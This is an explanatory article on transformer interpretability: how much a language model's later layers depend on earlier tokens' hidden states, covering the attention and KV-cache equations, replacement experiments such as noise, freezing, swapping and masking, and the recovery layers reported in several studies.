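# How much transformers depend on the hidden states of earlier tokens, layer by layer

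## What does a language model read from earlier tokens?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution. The usual design is the decoder-only transformer, a stack of layers with the same structure but different weights. The model represents each token as a vector, and each layer updates that vector, partly with information from the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's history is the tokens before it and the vectors the model holds for them.

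Researchers test how much the exact hidden states of earlier tokens matter by overwriting them partway through the layers, for example with noise, and measuring how much worse the predictions get. A few equations specify what a layer reads from earlier tokens, which determines what such a test can show.

### From prompt to prediction

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three language models 194 questions about capitals. Suppose one of these questions, "What is the capital of Italy?", splits into seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. (Splits vary by model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" alone, according to *PatchLens* by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026).) An embedding table turns each token into a vector. At this stage, the vector for "?" is the same in every prompt that contains it, apart from any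 information about its position.

Write $x_n^{\ell}$ for the hidden state of token $n$, the vector that represents it at the output of layer $\ell$, and $x_n^0$ for its embedding. Each layer holds an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and each block adds its output to the vector it received:

$$\hat{x}_n^{\ell} = x_n^{\ell-1} + a_n^{\ell}, \qquad x_n^{\ell} = \hat{x}_n^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{x}_n^{\ell})$$

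Here $a_n^{\ell}$ is the output of attention. The formulas leave out the normalisation that precedes each block. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the same two steps with the normalisation included.

Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so a hidden state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and points out that information stays in it unless a later layer deletes it. So if the vector for "?" takes in information about Italy at layer 12, it can still hold that information at layer 30 without reading from the earlier tokens again.

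After the last layer, $L$, the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary item. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Rome" gets the highest probability. The model does this at all seven positions. At "capital", for example, it computes probabilities for the next token, even though the prompt already fixes that token as "of".

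### How attention reads the history

The feed-forward block works on one token's vector at a time, as do the embedding and the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, so it could guess what usually comes after a question mark. In a full transformer, information about Italy from earlier tokens can reach the question mark's position only through attention.

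At layer $\ell$, attention multiplies hidden states by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values:

$$q_n^{\ell} = W_q^{\ell}\,x_n^{\ell-1}, \qquad k_i^{\ell} = W_k^{\ell}\,x_i^{\ell-1}, \qquad v_i^{\ell} = W_v^{\ell}\,x_i^{\ell-1}$$

The query of the current token $n$ meets the key of every token $i$ up to and including $n$ itself. The dot products, scaled by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, go through a softmax, and the resulting weights average the values:

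$$\alpha_{n,i}^{\ell} = \frac{\exp(q_n^{\ell}\cdot k_i^{\ell}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le n}\exp(q_n^{\ell}\cdot k_j^{\ell}/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad a_n^{\ell} = \sum_{i\le n}\alpha_{n,i}^{\ell}\,v_i^{\ell}$$

A real layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. It projects their results back to the full width of the hidden state and adds them up. Queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, and the values are the information it takes.

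As the superscripts show, the keys and values of layer $\ell$ are projections of earlier tokens' hidden states from layer $\ell-1$. For example, when layer 20 processes "?", it reads only layer 19's outputs for "What", "is" and the other earlier tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz stress that a layer has access to earlier tokens only through its keys and values.

The information that later tokens can read from an earlier token therefore changes with depth. At layer 1, the key and value of "Italy" come from its embedding alone. At layer 10, they come from a state that has been through nine layers, each of which could mix in information from "capital" and "of". That state might represent a country whose capital is in question, or already something close to Rome. The equations also allow the model to read the information separately from each token and combine it only at "?".

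It also helps to split the sum into the token's own share and the history's:

$$a_n^{\ell} = \alpha_{n,n}^{\ell}\,v_n^{\ell} + \sum_{i<n}\alpha_{n,i}^{\ell}\,v_i^{\ell}$$

Overwriting the hidden states of earlier tokens changes their values in the right-hand sum and also their keys. Through the softmax, the keys affect every attention weight, including $\alpha_{n,n}^{\ell}$, the weight on the current token. Overwriting can therefore lower accuracy by supplying wrong content or by disrupting the weights, and we can't tell which from the drop alone.

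A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. In trained models, much of it goes to an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives heavy attention regardless of its content. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of over 200 studies, report that in widely used models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. The name comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found that Llama-2-13B broke down when it could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, and recovered when it could also attend to four line breaks put in place of the text's lost opening, so the model needed some first tokens but their content hardly mattered. Researchers still disagree about what sinks are for. *Do New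 Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares the account that sinks take up weight when a head has nothing relevant to read with a rival account that they hold information the model collects later.

These equations don't apply to every layer of every current model. Some hybrid models combine ordinary attention with linear-attention layers, which carry a fixed-size recurrent state from token to token. This state is a running summary of the earlier tokens, and these layers don't keep a separate key and value for each one.

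### One vector, two jobs

Layer 10 uses the hidden state of "Italy" after layer 9 in two ways. It revises that state into the next hidden state of "Italy", as part of predicting what follows the word. It also projects the state into a key and a value, which "?" and every later token can read.

Training pulls on both uses. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, make this precise by splitting the gradient, the signal that tells the training procedure how to adjust the weights. Let $\ell_i$ (not to be confused with the layer index) be the error in predicting the token after position $i$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. Up to a constant factor, position $i$ contributes

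$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \;+\; \sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The left-hand term improves the position's own prediction, and the sum improves the keys and values that the position supplies to later ones. If a training text contains the question about Italy and the model gives "Rome" too little probability after "?", part of the correction passes back through attention into the computation at "Italy". Monea and colleagues suspect that the two demands compete for room in one vector, and their models predicted better when each demand had its own stream.

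The features that help to predict the word after "Italy" may also be useful at later tokens, so none of this requires the model to compute anything at "Italy" solely for those tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this possibility "breadcrumbs". In the alternative, which it calls "pre-caching", the model computes features for later tokens even when they are irrelevant to predicting the next one.

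Later tokens may depend on the hidden states of earlier tokens much more at some layers than at others, and the replacement experiments all test how exact those states have to be at each layer. For example, layer 25 at "?" might need the true states of the six words before it, or it might need only their states from an earlier layer, such as layer 15, or random numbers of the right overall size. We can't tell from the architecture, because every layer has the same form and reads the earlier tokens' states, but a layer can make little use of what it reads.

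### Prefill, decode and the cache

A token never attends to tokens after it, so the hidden states of "Italy" don't depend on what follows. The model can therefore compute their keys and values once and keep them. These stored vectors, one set per layer, make up the KV cache.

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all seven prompt tokens in parallel, and each layer stores their keys and values in the cache. The model then predicts "Rome" from the final hidden state of "?". In decode, the model processes one new token at a time. It embeds "Rome" and passes it through the layers. Each layer compares the query for "Rome" with the cached keys, and adds the key and value for "Rome" to the cache for the next step.

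The cache gets large. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of how serving systems manage the cache, gives its size in bytes as $2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads, $D$ the length of each head's vectors, $S$ the number of tokens and $b$ the bytes per number. The 2 counts keys and values separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and eight key-value heads with vectors of length 128, so at two bytes per number it needs 128 KiB per token. The question about Italy therefore takes up a little under 1 MiB, and *Stream2LLM* (2026) puts the total for 32,000 tokens at about 4 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model of the same family needs about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens, and each decode step reads all of it. If the upper layers could work with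 a less detailed record of earlier tokens, much of that memory and traffic would be unnecessary.

A token's top-layer output, $x_i^{L}$, never enters the cache, because layer $L$ makes its keys and values from $x_i^{L-1}$ and there is no layer $L+1$. It goes only to the unembedding. For the first six tokens of the example, this output is not used during generation, since the prompt already supplies the words that follow them. Training cannot shape it for use by later tokens either, because the sum over later positions in the gradient is zero for the last feed-forward block. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, saw the effect in a model with separate slots for storing context and for predicting, where removing the top layer from the storage slots did not hurt performance.

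Replacing earlier tokens' hidden states at the output of the last layer therefore cannot harm the model's predictions, whatever the model has learned, and replacing them one layer lower disturbs only one round of attention. Because the architecture guarantees some robustness near the top, the informative cases are those where robustness begins much further down.

The top state $x_i^L$ affects later tokens only through the emitted word. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two channels between positions. Attention carries hidden states upward, from layer $\ell-1$ at one token to layer $\ell$ at a later one. Information gets back down to the lower layers only through the output. The model turns the top state into a distribution, picks one token from it, and feeds that token's embedding into the bottom layer.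 With a vocabulary of 100,000, the token carries at most about 17 bits. If the model emits "Rome", the next step receives that word but no direct record of whether "Milan" was almost as likely.

The limit also applies below the top layer. Information that first appears at "Italy" in layer 25 is available to "?" only from layer 26 upward. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) proposed letting every layer read earlier tokens' states from all layers, but this gives up parallel training across positions. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, December 2026) lets each block read the deeper outputs of the token just before it and keeps most of that parallelism.

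### Measuring the damage

The obvious measure is whether the model still answers "Rome". It is a coarse one. Suppose the untouched model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 and "Milan" 0.1, and that after a replacement the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. A model that always outputs its most probable token still gets the question right, yet the replacement plainly did something. KL divergence captures this by comparing the whole distributions, $P$ from the original model and $Q$ from the altered one:

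$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum is over the vocabulary, and the result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and about 0.23 nats in the example.

The logit lens is a different tool, which inspects hidden states at middle layers. It sends a state straight through the unembedding, skipping the remaining layers, to see which tokens rank highest. If "Rome" ranks first at layer 20 of "?", the state probably contained the answer by then. If "Rome" doesn't rank first, that is weaker evidence that the answer is missing, because a state can hold what the next layers need in a form that the unembedding does not pick up. Lincroft and colleagues add that the lens shows what information is present in a state, not what the model goes on to use. The results are also harder to read for some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions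 from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers is often the input token.

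## How can the history be replaced, and what does each replacement test?

Take the question about Italy again and stop the model after layer 20. A replacement experiment overwrites the hidden states of the six tokens before "?", leaves "?" alone and lets the remaining layers run:

```
run layers 1 to k on all tokens
for every token i before the current one:
    x[i] = replacement for x[i]
run layers k+1 to L
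compare the prediction with the untouched model's
```

The experimenter repeats this for each k and plots performance against k. The hidden state of "?" still contains any information added to it in layers 1 to k, so this tests whether the model can produce "Rome" from that state and a damaged history.

### Noise replacement

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used two kinds of noise. Their "shuffle" permutes the coordinates within each token's vector. It does not exchange vectors between tokens: the state at "Italy" still consists of Italy's own numbers, in the wrong places. Their "random" draws a new vector $g$, with coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, and rescales it to the old norm. With $P_\pi$ for a random permutation of coordinates, the two are

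$$\text{shuffle: } \tilde{x}_i^{k} = P_\pi\, x_i^{k}, \qquad \text{random: } \tilde{x}_i^{k} = \lVert x_i^{k}\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Suppose the state of "Italy" after layer 20 has only four numbers, (2, −1, 0, 2), so its norm is 3. One possible shuffle is (0, 2, −1, 2), which has the same norm because it contains the same numbers. For the random version, suppose we draw (−0.8, 0.4, 1.6, 0.8), which has a norm of 2. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives (−1.2, 0.6, 2.4, 1.2), which has a norm of 3, like the original.

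Now let one row of layer 21's value matrix be (1, 0, 0, 1), so that it adds the first and fourth coordinates. It gives 4 for the true state, 2 for the shuffled one and 0 for the random one. The weights respond to particular directions in the vector, and noise replaces the original direction while keeping the overall size. Shuffling also preserves any unusually large number, but usually moves it to a coordinate where the weights aren't trained to handle it. In a real model with 4,096 coordinates, very little of the original direction survives, because the cosine between a vector and a random one is typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

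Matching the norm matters because the noise vector's length affects later layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and those additions would barely change a much longer noise vector but would soon outweigh a very short one. Layer 21 itself would compute the same keys and values from a vector twice as long, because the models that Csordás and colleagues describe normalise a hidden state before attention uses it, and the usual method divides the vector by its own size.

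Replacing the history with noise tests whether its content matters at all above layer k. If the model still answers "Rome", the upper layers did not need the content for this question. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have needed the content or may be unable to process vectors unlike any it normally produces.

### Freezing

Freezing keeps the true states but stops updating them:

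$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{k} \quad \text{for all } \ell > k \text{ and } i < n$$

Continue the example, and suppose that in the untouched model layer 21 adds (0, 1, 1, 0) to the state of "Italy" and layer 22 adds (1, 0, 1, −1). The layers above 20 then read the following states for "Italy":

| Intervention after layer 20 | Layer 21 reads | Layer 22 reads | Layer 23 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 1, 2) | (3, 0, 2, 1) |
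| Freezing | (2, −1, 0, 2) | (2, −1, 0, 2) | (2, −1, 0, 2) |
| Shuffle | (0, 2, −1, 2) | the shuffled state plus a new update | the same plus another update |
| Random | (−1.2, 0.6, 2.4, 1.2) | the random state plus a new update | the same plus another update |

Freezing the earlier tokens' hidden states at layer 20 keeps everything computed for them up to that layer but removes their later processing. It therefore tests whether the upper layers need more processed states from those tokens or can work with the layer-20 ones.

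The table also shows that freezing at layer 20 first affects layer 22, because layer 21 reads the output of layer 20 anyway. Freezing at layer $L-1$ therefore changes nothing, whereas noise at layer $L-1$ still affects attention in the last layer. This offset alone can explain a freezing curve that recovers one layer before a noise curve.

If the history is frozen at layer 20, layer 30 applies its key and value matrices to layer 20's outputs, although they were trained on layer 29's. A drop in performance could therefore mean that the history needed more processing or that the matrices don't fit the earlier layer's outputs.

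Csordás and colleagues in effect ran a single-layer version of this experiment. They picked a position in the text, skipped one layer for all tokens up to that position, ran the other layers as usual, and measured the effect only on later tokens. This tests whether later tokens depend on that layer's update to the earlier ones.

### Swapping and averaging

Swapping replaces the state of "Italy" at layer k with the layer-k state of "France" from the prompt "What is the capital of France?". The model itself produces the new vector at that depth, for the same kind of word in the same kind of sentence, so only the country is wrong. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz paired countries whose names have the same number of tokens, so that each state had a counterpart.

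We know both ends of this curve in advance. Swapping the embeddings, before layer 1, is equivalent to typing "France", so a model that can name France's capital will answer "Paris". Swapping at the output of the last layer cannot affect the answer, which stays "Rome". The experiment finds where the answer changes. An answer of "Paris" is more informative than a failure under noise, because it shows that the layers above k used the country information from that position. An answer of "Rome" is less conclusive, because the current token may already have collected the country, or other tokens after "Italy" may hold copies that the swap did not change.

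*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) distinguishes this kind of replacement from editing the input. Changing a word in the prompt shows that the model is sensitive to that word, but not where the model uses it. Replacing the hidden state at one position across a range of layers narrows down where, but does not identify which feature of the state mattered.

Swapping can also test what a state contains, if the experimenter puts that state into the current token instead of the history. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this with school maths problems. They took one token's state from a run in which the model reasoned step by step and put it at the last position of a run in which the model had to answer directly. This often led to the right answer. When they replaced the states that had worked with random vectors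 of the same norm, 20.7% of the swaps still gave the right answer. Some of the apparent transfer therefore comes from merely disturbing the model, and a swap needs a noise control to rule this out.

A milder replacement is the average vector. Csordás and colleagues call it "residual erasure". They averaged the hidden states at a given layer over many maths problems and all token positions, and put the result in place of one token's state at that layer:

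$$x_t^{k} \leftarrow \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} x_{(m)}^{k}$$

The sum runs over $M$ states from other texts. The average keeps what all tokens have in common at that depth and removes what is specific to token $t$. Repeating the replacement at higher layers shows how far up the model still uses that token's own information. However, the average has a smaller norm than a typical state, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel.

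### Masking and skipping attention

Masking stops the current token from attending to earlier tokens' states without changing the states themselves. The experimenter sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. *Map the Flow* (2025) uses this method to trace how information travels through models that answer questions about videos, and measures the percentage change in the probability of the original answer.

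The remaining weights still have to sum to one. If masking removes a total weight of $A$ from token $n$'s attention, each surviving weight becomes

$$\alpha'_{n,i} = \frac{\alpha_{n,i}}{1-A}$$

Suppose a head at "?" puts a weight of 0.6 on the first token, 0.3 on "Italy" and 0.1 on "?" itself. Masking "Italy" raises the other two weights to about 0.86 and 0.14, which keeps their ratio at six to one. Masking the first token as well leaves "?" with a weight of 1 on itself, ten times the original. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which extra keys shrink all the original weights by the same factor, as long as the original queries and keys stay fixed.

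Skipping attention is more drastic. The layer applies only its feed-forward block, so the attention output is zero and "?" loses even its own value vector:

$$x_n^{\ell} = x_n^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(x_n^{\ell-1}) \quad \text{for all } \ell \ge k$$

In the example, the head outputs the full value vector of "?" under complete masking and nothing under skipping. Both methods cut off the history, but they leave the current token with different inputs, so their results may differ. Masking tests whether a layer needs to read certain tokens, while skipping tests whether the layer needs an attention block at all.

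Masking a single layer is often a weak test. If "?" cannot read "Italy" at layer 15, it can still read it at layer 16, and whatever it read at layer 14 remains in its state. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, therefore masks windows of three, five or seven layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks connections between names and descriptions in windows of four layers, and as a control blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers. Without that control, we couldn't tell whether the model needed this particular connection or would have done worse with any connection blocked.

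Information can also pass indirectly through other tokens. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) masks an earlier reply in a conversation either from only the final generated tokens or from every position after the reply. The difference between the two results estimates how much of the reply's influence passes through the tokens in between.

### Hidden states or cached vectors

Overwriting the hidden state of "Italy" at layer 20 changes its keys and values at every layer above, because the token's state at each of those layers builds on the overwritten one. More generally, Ding and colleagues state that a change to the prompt's states at some depth acts only through the layers above. The keys and values already computed in the layers below don't change.

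An experimenter who edits the KV cache can damage layer 21 without changing what layer 22 reads from the earlier tokens. The damage can then climb only through the current token's own state. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*, edited the cache of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, and tested it on 200 questions about short passages. They also graded the noise. To reach a chosen cosine $c$ with the original vector, they added noise whose size relative to the original was

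$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{c^2}-1}$$

A cosine of 0.995, for instance, takes noise a tenth the size of the vector.

Editing the cache also lets researchers damage keys and values separately, which separates the effect of disrupted attention weights (damaged keys) from that of wrong content (damaged values). Deng and colleagues did this on passages with the answer blanked out, where the undamaged model scored 18%. Replacing 5% of the value coordinates with noise lowered the score to 17.5%, while doing the same to the keys lowered it to 1.8%. Disrupting the weights was therefore far worse than corrupting the content on this task. However, they tested only one model, and they note that a task that depends on finding one short span in a passage is probably close to the worst case for damaged keys.

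In preliminary runs, shared hidden states stayed useful down to a cosine similarity of about 0.90, while replacement keys had already failed near 0.995. Those runs used a different procedure and different baselines, so they don't establish that replacing hidden states requires less precision than replacing keys.

### Which layers and which tokens

Replacing hidden states at layer k disturbs every layer above k. Deng and colleagues also ran the cache experiment starting from the bottom, damaging layers 1 to $\ell$ and leaving the rest exact. Their curve shows whether intact upper layers can compensate for damaged lower ones. Damage increases with $\ell$, whereas it decreases with k. Because every damaged range began at layer 1, the experiment cannot single out a sensitive layer in the middle.

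A change that stays local is more useful for finding layers that build directly on one another. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recorded how that layer's output changed, without passing the change on. A change that propagates mixes direct effects with their downstream effects.

The number of altered tokens also matters. If only "Italy" receives noise, its position can still attend to the true states of "capital" and "of" at layer 21 and recover part of the lost information. If all six tokens receive noise, their states cannot recover any information about the prompt, because the only true state left is that of "?", which comes after them and which they cannot attend to.

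The first token is often an attention sink, so overwriting it may disrupt the attention weights in every head that uses it, whatever the other tokens contain. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz altered all earlier tokens, including the first, so losing the sink may explain some of the damage they measured. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of keeping the first token visible in versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with the prompt masked from their top eight layers during generation. The average benchmark score was 49.1 with the whole prompt masked and 51.2 with the first token visible, compared with 51.4 for a model with full access. The remaining tokens kept their original position numbers, so a change in numbering cannot explain the difference.

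However, those models could adapt to the mask during fine-tuning, so their results show what a model can learn to do without. Masking a finished model tests what it already relies on. A model that fails when masked after training can still succeed if it is fine-tuned with the mask.

### Once, or at every generated token

Altering the history once or at every step makes no difference for a one-token answer such as "Rome", but the choice can matter a lot for a longer answer. If the experimenter alters the history only once, during prefill, the six earlier tokens have damaged keys and values in the upper layers of the cache for the rest of the reply. The "?" and each generated token keep their unaltered keys and values, which later tokens can attend to at every layer. If the experimenter alters the history again at each step, "?" and "Rome" also lose their upper-layer states, because each token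 becomes part of the history once the model moves on to the next one.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz define their replacements for a generic token $n$ and all tokens before it. Taken literally, this means replacing the states again at each generation step, but they don't say whether they do this or whether they redraw the noise each time. The choice doesn't matter for their arithmetic task, where answers are single digits, but it could affect how much the replacement damages their news summaries, which run to many tokens. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* specifies that a state is replaced once during prefill, after which the model generates normally.

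When Oh and colleagues also stopped the top eight layers from reading previously generated tokens, the average score fell from 51.2 to 47.2.

In both versions, layers 1 to k keep an intact history, so each new token can gather information from the prompt again before reaching the layers whose history was replaced. Good performance on a long summary therefore doesn't mean that the model processed the article once and could then do without it.

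### Reading the critical layer and the recovery layer off a curve

Here is an invented accuracy curve for a 32-layer model that answers 90% of questions correctly when nobody interferes:

| Replacement after layer | 12 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 0 | 2 | 41 | 68 | 81 | 85 | 88 | 89 | 90 |

The critical layer is the last one at which replacing the history still leaves accuracy at about chance. In this curve it is layer 16. It's usually easy to find because accuracy jumps just above it, but you need to know the chance level, which is close to zero for capitals and about one in ten for sums with single-digit answers. If accuracy climbs steadily from the bottom layer up, there is no clear critical layer.

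The recovery layer is the lowest layer from which performance stays within a chosen tolerance of the untouched model's. It is layer 22 with a tolerance of ten percentage points, 24 with five, 28 with one, and 30 with none. Depending on the tolerance, the same curve can therefore support the claim that the model withstands damage to the history in its top ten layers or only in its top two.

A very strict tolerance can also mislead, because on a test of 194 questions one percentage point is about two questions, and a gap that small could be luck. It also matters whether the tolerance is in points or in proportion to the baseline, since a loss of five points is about 6% of the baseline for a model that starts at 90% and 10% for one that starts at 50%. The word "stays" matters in the definition because a curve can reach the baseline at one layer and drop again at the next.

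KL divergence is a finer measure than accuracy, so a curve based on it will often recover later. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) turns the divergence into a score between layers, though for the opposite operation. It deletes a model's earlier reasoning from the history, then restores the original state at the end of the prompt at one layer $\ell$, and computes

$$\mathrm{Repair}(\ell) = 1 - \frac{D(P_{\text{full}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}}^{\ell})}{D(P_{\text{full}}\,\|\,P_{\text{deleted}})}$$

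A score of 1 means that the predictions match those with the full history, and 0 means that restoring the state did not help. At the last layer, the restored state goes straight to the output, so any score other than 1 indicates a bug in the code. Similarly, a replacement experiment has a bug if noise in the history at the last layer's output changes the prediction at all.

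## At which layer do models recover from a damaged history?

On simple factual questions, models with 32 layers recover from a frozen history at about layer 15, and from noise at about layers 20 to 25. On other tasks they recover later, and sometimes not at all. These figures come from Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, who were the first to ask the question in this form and presented their study at a workshop in November 2024.

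Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested three general-purpose models, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, and a mathematics model, Llemma-7B, which builds on the programming model Code Llama. All four have 32 layers and 6 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The tasks were naming capitals, adding one-digit numbers, answering questions about a passage (from the SQuAD dataset) and summarizing news articles (from CNN/Daily Mail). The table gives the layer from which each model did about as well as with an intact history. Most of the figures are approximate, and "never" means at no layer they report.

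| Task and model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals: Llama2, Mistral, Yi | 15 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| One-digit sums: Llemma | 16 | 29 | never |
| SQuAD: Llama2 | 18 or 20 | 25–27 | 27 |
| SQuAD: Yi | 25 | never | never |
| SQuAD: Mistral | 30 or never | never | never |
| Summaries: Llama2 | 20 | never | never |
| Summaries: Mistral, Yi | never, but close | never | never |

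Freezing does the least harm on every task. It starts to affect attention one layer later than noise does, but that offset is much too small to explain gaps of five layers or more.

### Capitals

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz put one solved example before each of the 194 questions about capitals so that the models would answer "Rome" and not "The capital of Italy is Rome". They counted only exact matches. The example is part of the history, so noise destroys it along with the question. A model that had already identified the country but not the format might therefore answer in a full sentence and be marked wrong.

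All three models kept their normal accuracy when the history was frozen from about layer 15 upward. With noise, they kept it only when the damage began in roughly the top 30% of the layers. For example, a model can still answer "Rome" if the history is frozen at layer 16, but it does much worse if noise starts there. The simplest explanation is that the layers above 16 still read the country from the earlier tokens, but an out-of-date version is enough. The state of "Italy" would then contain the necessary information by the middle of the model, and moving it to the last token would take another five to ten layers.

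In almost every case, accuracy rose sharply just above a critical layer rather than smoothly with depth. The lowest critical layer was layer 8, for freezing in Llama2-7B. That model could answer some of the questions even when its upper layers read states of "Italy" that had been through only nine layers.

The highest critical layer was 25, for shuffled states in Yi-6B. This doesn't fit well with the statement that all models tolerate noise in the top 30% of the layers, which starts at about layer 23. If Yi-6B is near chance at layer 25, it can recover only at layer 26 or above, in the top fifth of the model. The 70% figure for noise is therefore typical, with at least one clear exception on the easiest of the four tasks.

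### Italy and France

Swapping avoids the unnatural vectors that noise introduces. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz swapped the two countries in the lower two thirds of the layers, the models answered "Paris". When they swapped them in the top third, from about layer 21, the models still answered "Rome". Each model had a clear transition point between the two answers. The models therefore had not finished reading the country from earlier tokens by the middle layers, which supports the explanation above for the gap between freezing and noise.

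The answer "Rome" in the top third of layers could still come from copies of the country at later tokens. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) swapped hidden states at two positions in 83 cases where two prompts ask the same thing about different entities. In the early and middle layers, swapping the state of the entity's token changed the answer to the other entity 90–100% of the time, while swapping the state of the final token did so about 2.4% of the time. In the late layers, swapping the entity's token changed the answer only 2–4% of the time, and swapping the final token changed it 88–97% of the time. By then the final token's state determined which entity the model named, so we don't need copies at other tokens to explain why Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's models kept answering "Rome".

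A test of copying suggests that the transfer happens at similar layers. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes experiments in which only a limited window of layers could read the right name from the context. Windows in the second half of the model were enough to produce the name. Much of the copying depended on a group of middle-to-late layers, and the last group contributed little. The early layers did not extract the name, but the later ones succeeded much more often if the early layers had attended to the same position, even when a different name was there at the time. So the early layers seem to prepare for the later reading in a way that doesn't depend on the name itself. Unlike naming capitals, this task requires the model to repeat a name rather than recall a fact about it.

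### One-digit sums

The three general-purpose models did so badly at arithmetic that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz switched to Llemma-7B. They used 110 problems with two terms, such as "1+2=", and 1,210 with three, such as "1+2+3=". Every answer is a single non-negative digit.

The sizes of the two sets suggest that they contain every problem of this kind. Two digits can form 55 additions with a one-digit result and 55 subtractions with a non-negative result, for a total of 110 two-term problems. Each can be extended in eleven ways, which gives 110 × 11 = 1,210 three-term problems. From a result of 3, for instance, you can add any digit from 0 to 6 or subtract any digit from 0 to 3. Each digit is the answer equally often, so a model that always gives the same digit scores exactly 10%. With an intact history, Llemma-7B scored about 80% on the two-term problems and 50% on the three-term ones.

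Freezing was harmless from layer 16 on both sets. Noise was harmless only in about the top 10% of layers, roughly the last three, and accuracy rose gradually towards that point. The trends were similar for two and three terms, despite the large difference in accuracy. If Llemma-7B used more layers for longer sums, we would expect it to recover later on three terms. Csordás and colleagues later similarly found that Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use more layers for harder mathematics problems.

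On the other three tasks, skipping the attention block in the upper layers did about as much harm as shuffling. On sums, it reduced Llemma-7B to chance whichever layer the skipping started from. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token of a sum matters to the answer, so the model has to use attention all the way to the top layer. The premise is reasonable, since a question about capitals can still be answered without the word "What", but "1+2+3=" can't be answered if a digit is missing.

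However, a later experiment shows that a model can solve sums without reading the numbers all the way up. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the smallest amount of reading that still lets Llama-3-8B add three numbers between 0 and 100. This model also has 32 layers, and they restricted them as follows:

- In the first 15 layers, no token could pick up the values of the other numbers. To ensure this, they replaced each token's state after layer 15 with its average over other sums with the same token in the same place.
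- In the 16th and 17th layers, the last token could read all the earlier ones.
- In the remaining 15 layers, the last token could read only itself and the first token of the prompt, a special marker that usually serves as the attention sink.

From the 16th layer on, the other tokens could also attend only to themselves and the first token. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems the full model solved, so two layers of wider attention were enough.

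They then returned to the full model and blocked the last token from attending to the numbers, one layer at a time. Blocking the 16th layer caused a large drop in performance on every type of sum, and blocking the 17th did the same on all but two. Neighbouring layers can often make up for a single masked one, so drops this large suggest that these two layers do something the others can't.

These results are consistent with the freezing result for Llemma-7B. If the model does no further useful computation at the digits' positions after its middle layers, it does no harm to stop updating them there. The results also suggest another reason why noise was harmful even in the upper layers. Mamidanna and colleagues found that removing attention to the first token had a "devastating" effect on performance. Noise overwrites that token along with the digits, and it fills the history with meaningless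 vectors that the last token still attends to. Bad input in the upper layers may therefore have hurt Llemma-7B's performance even if the model didn't need the digits there.

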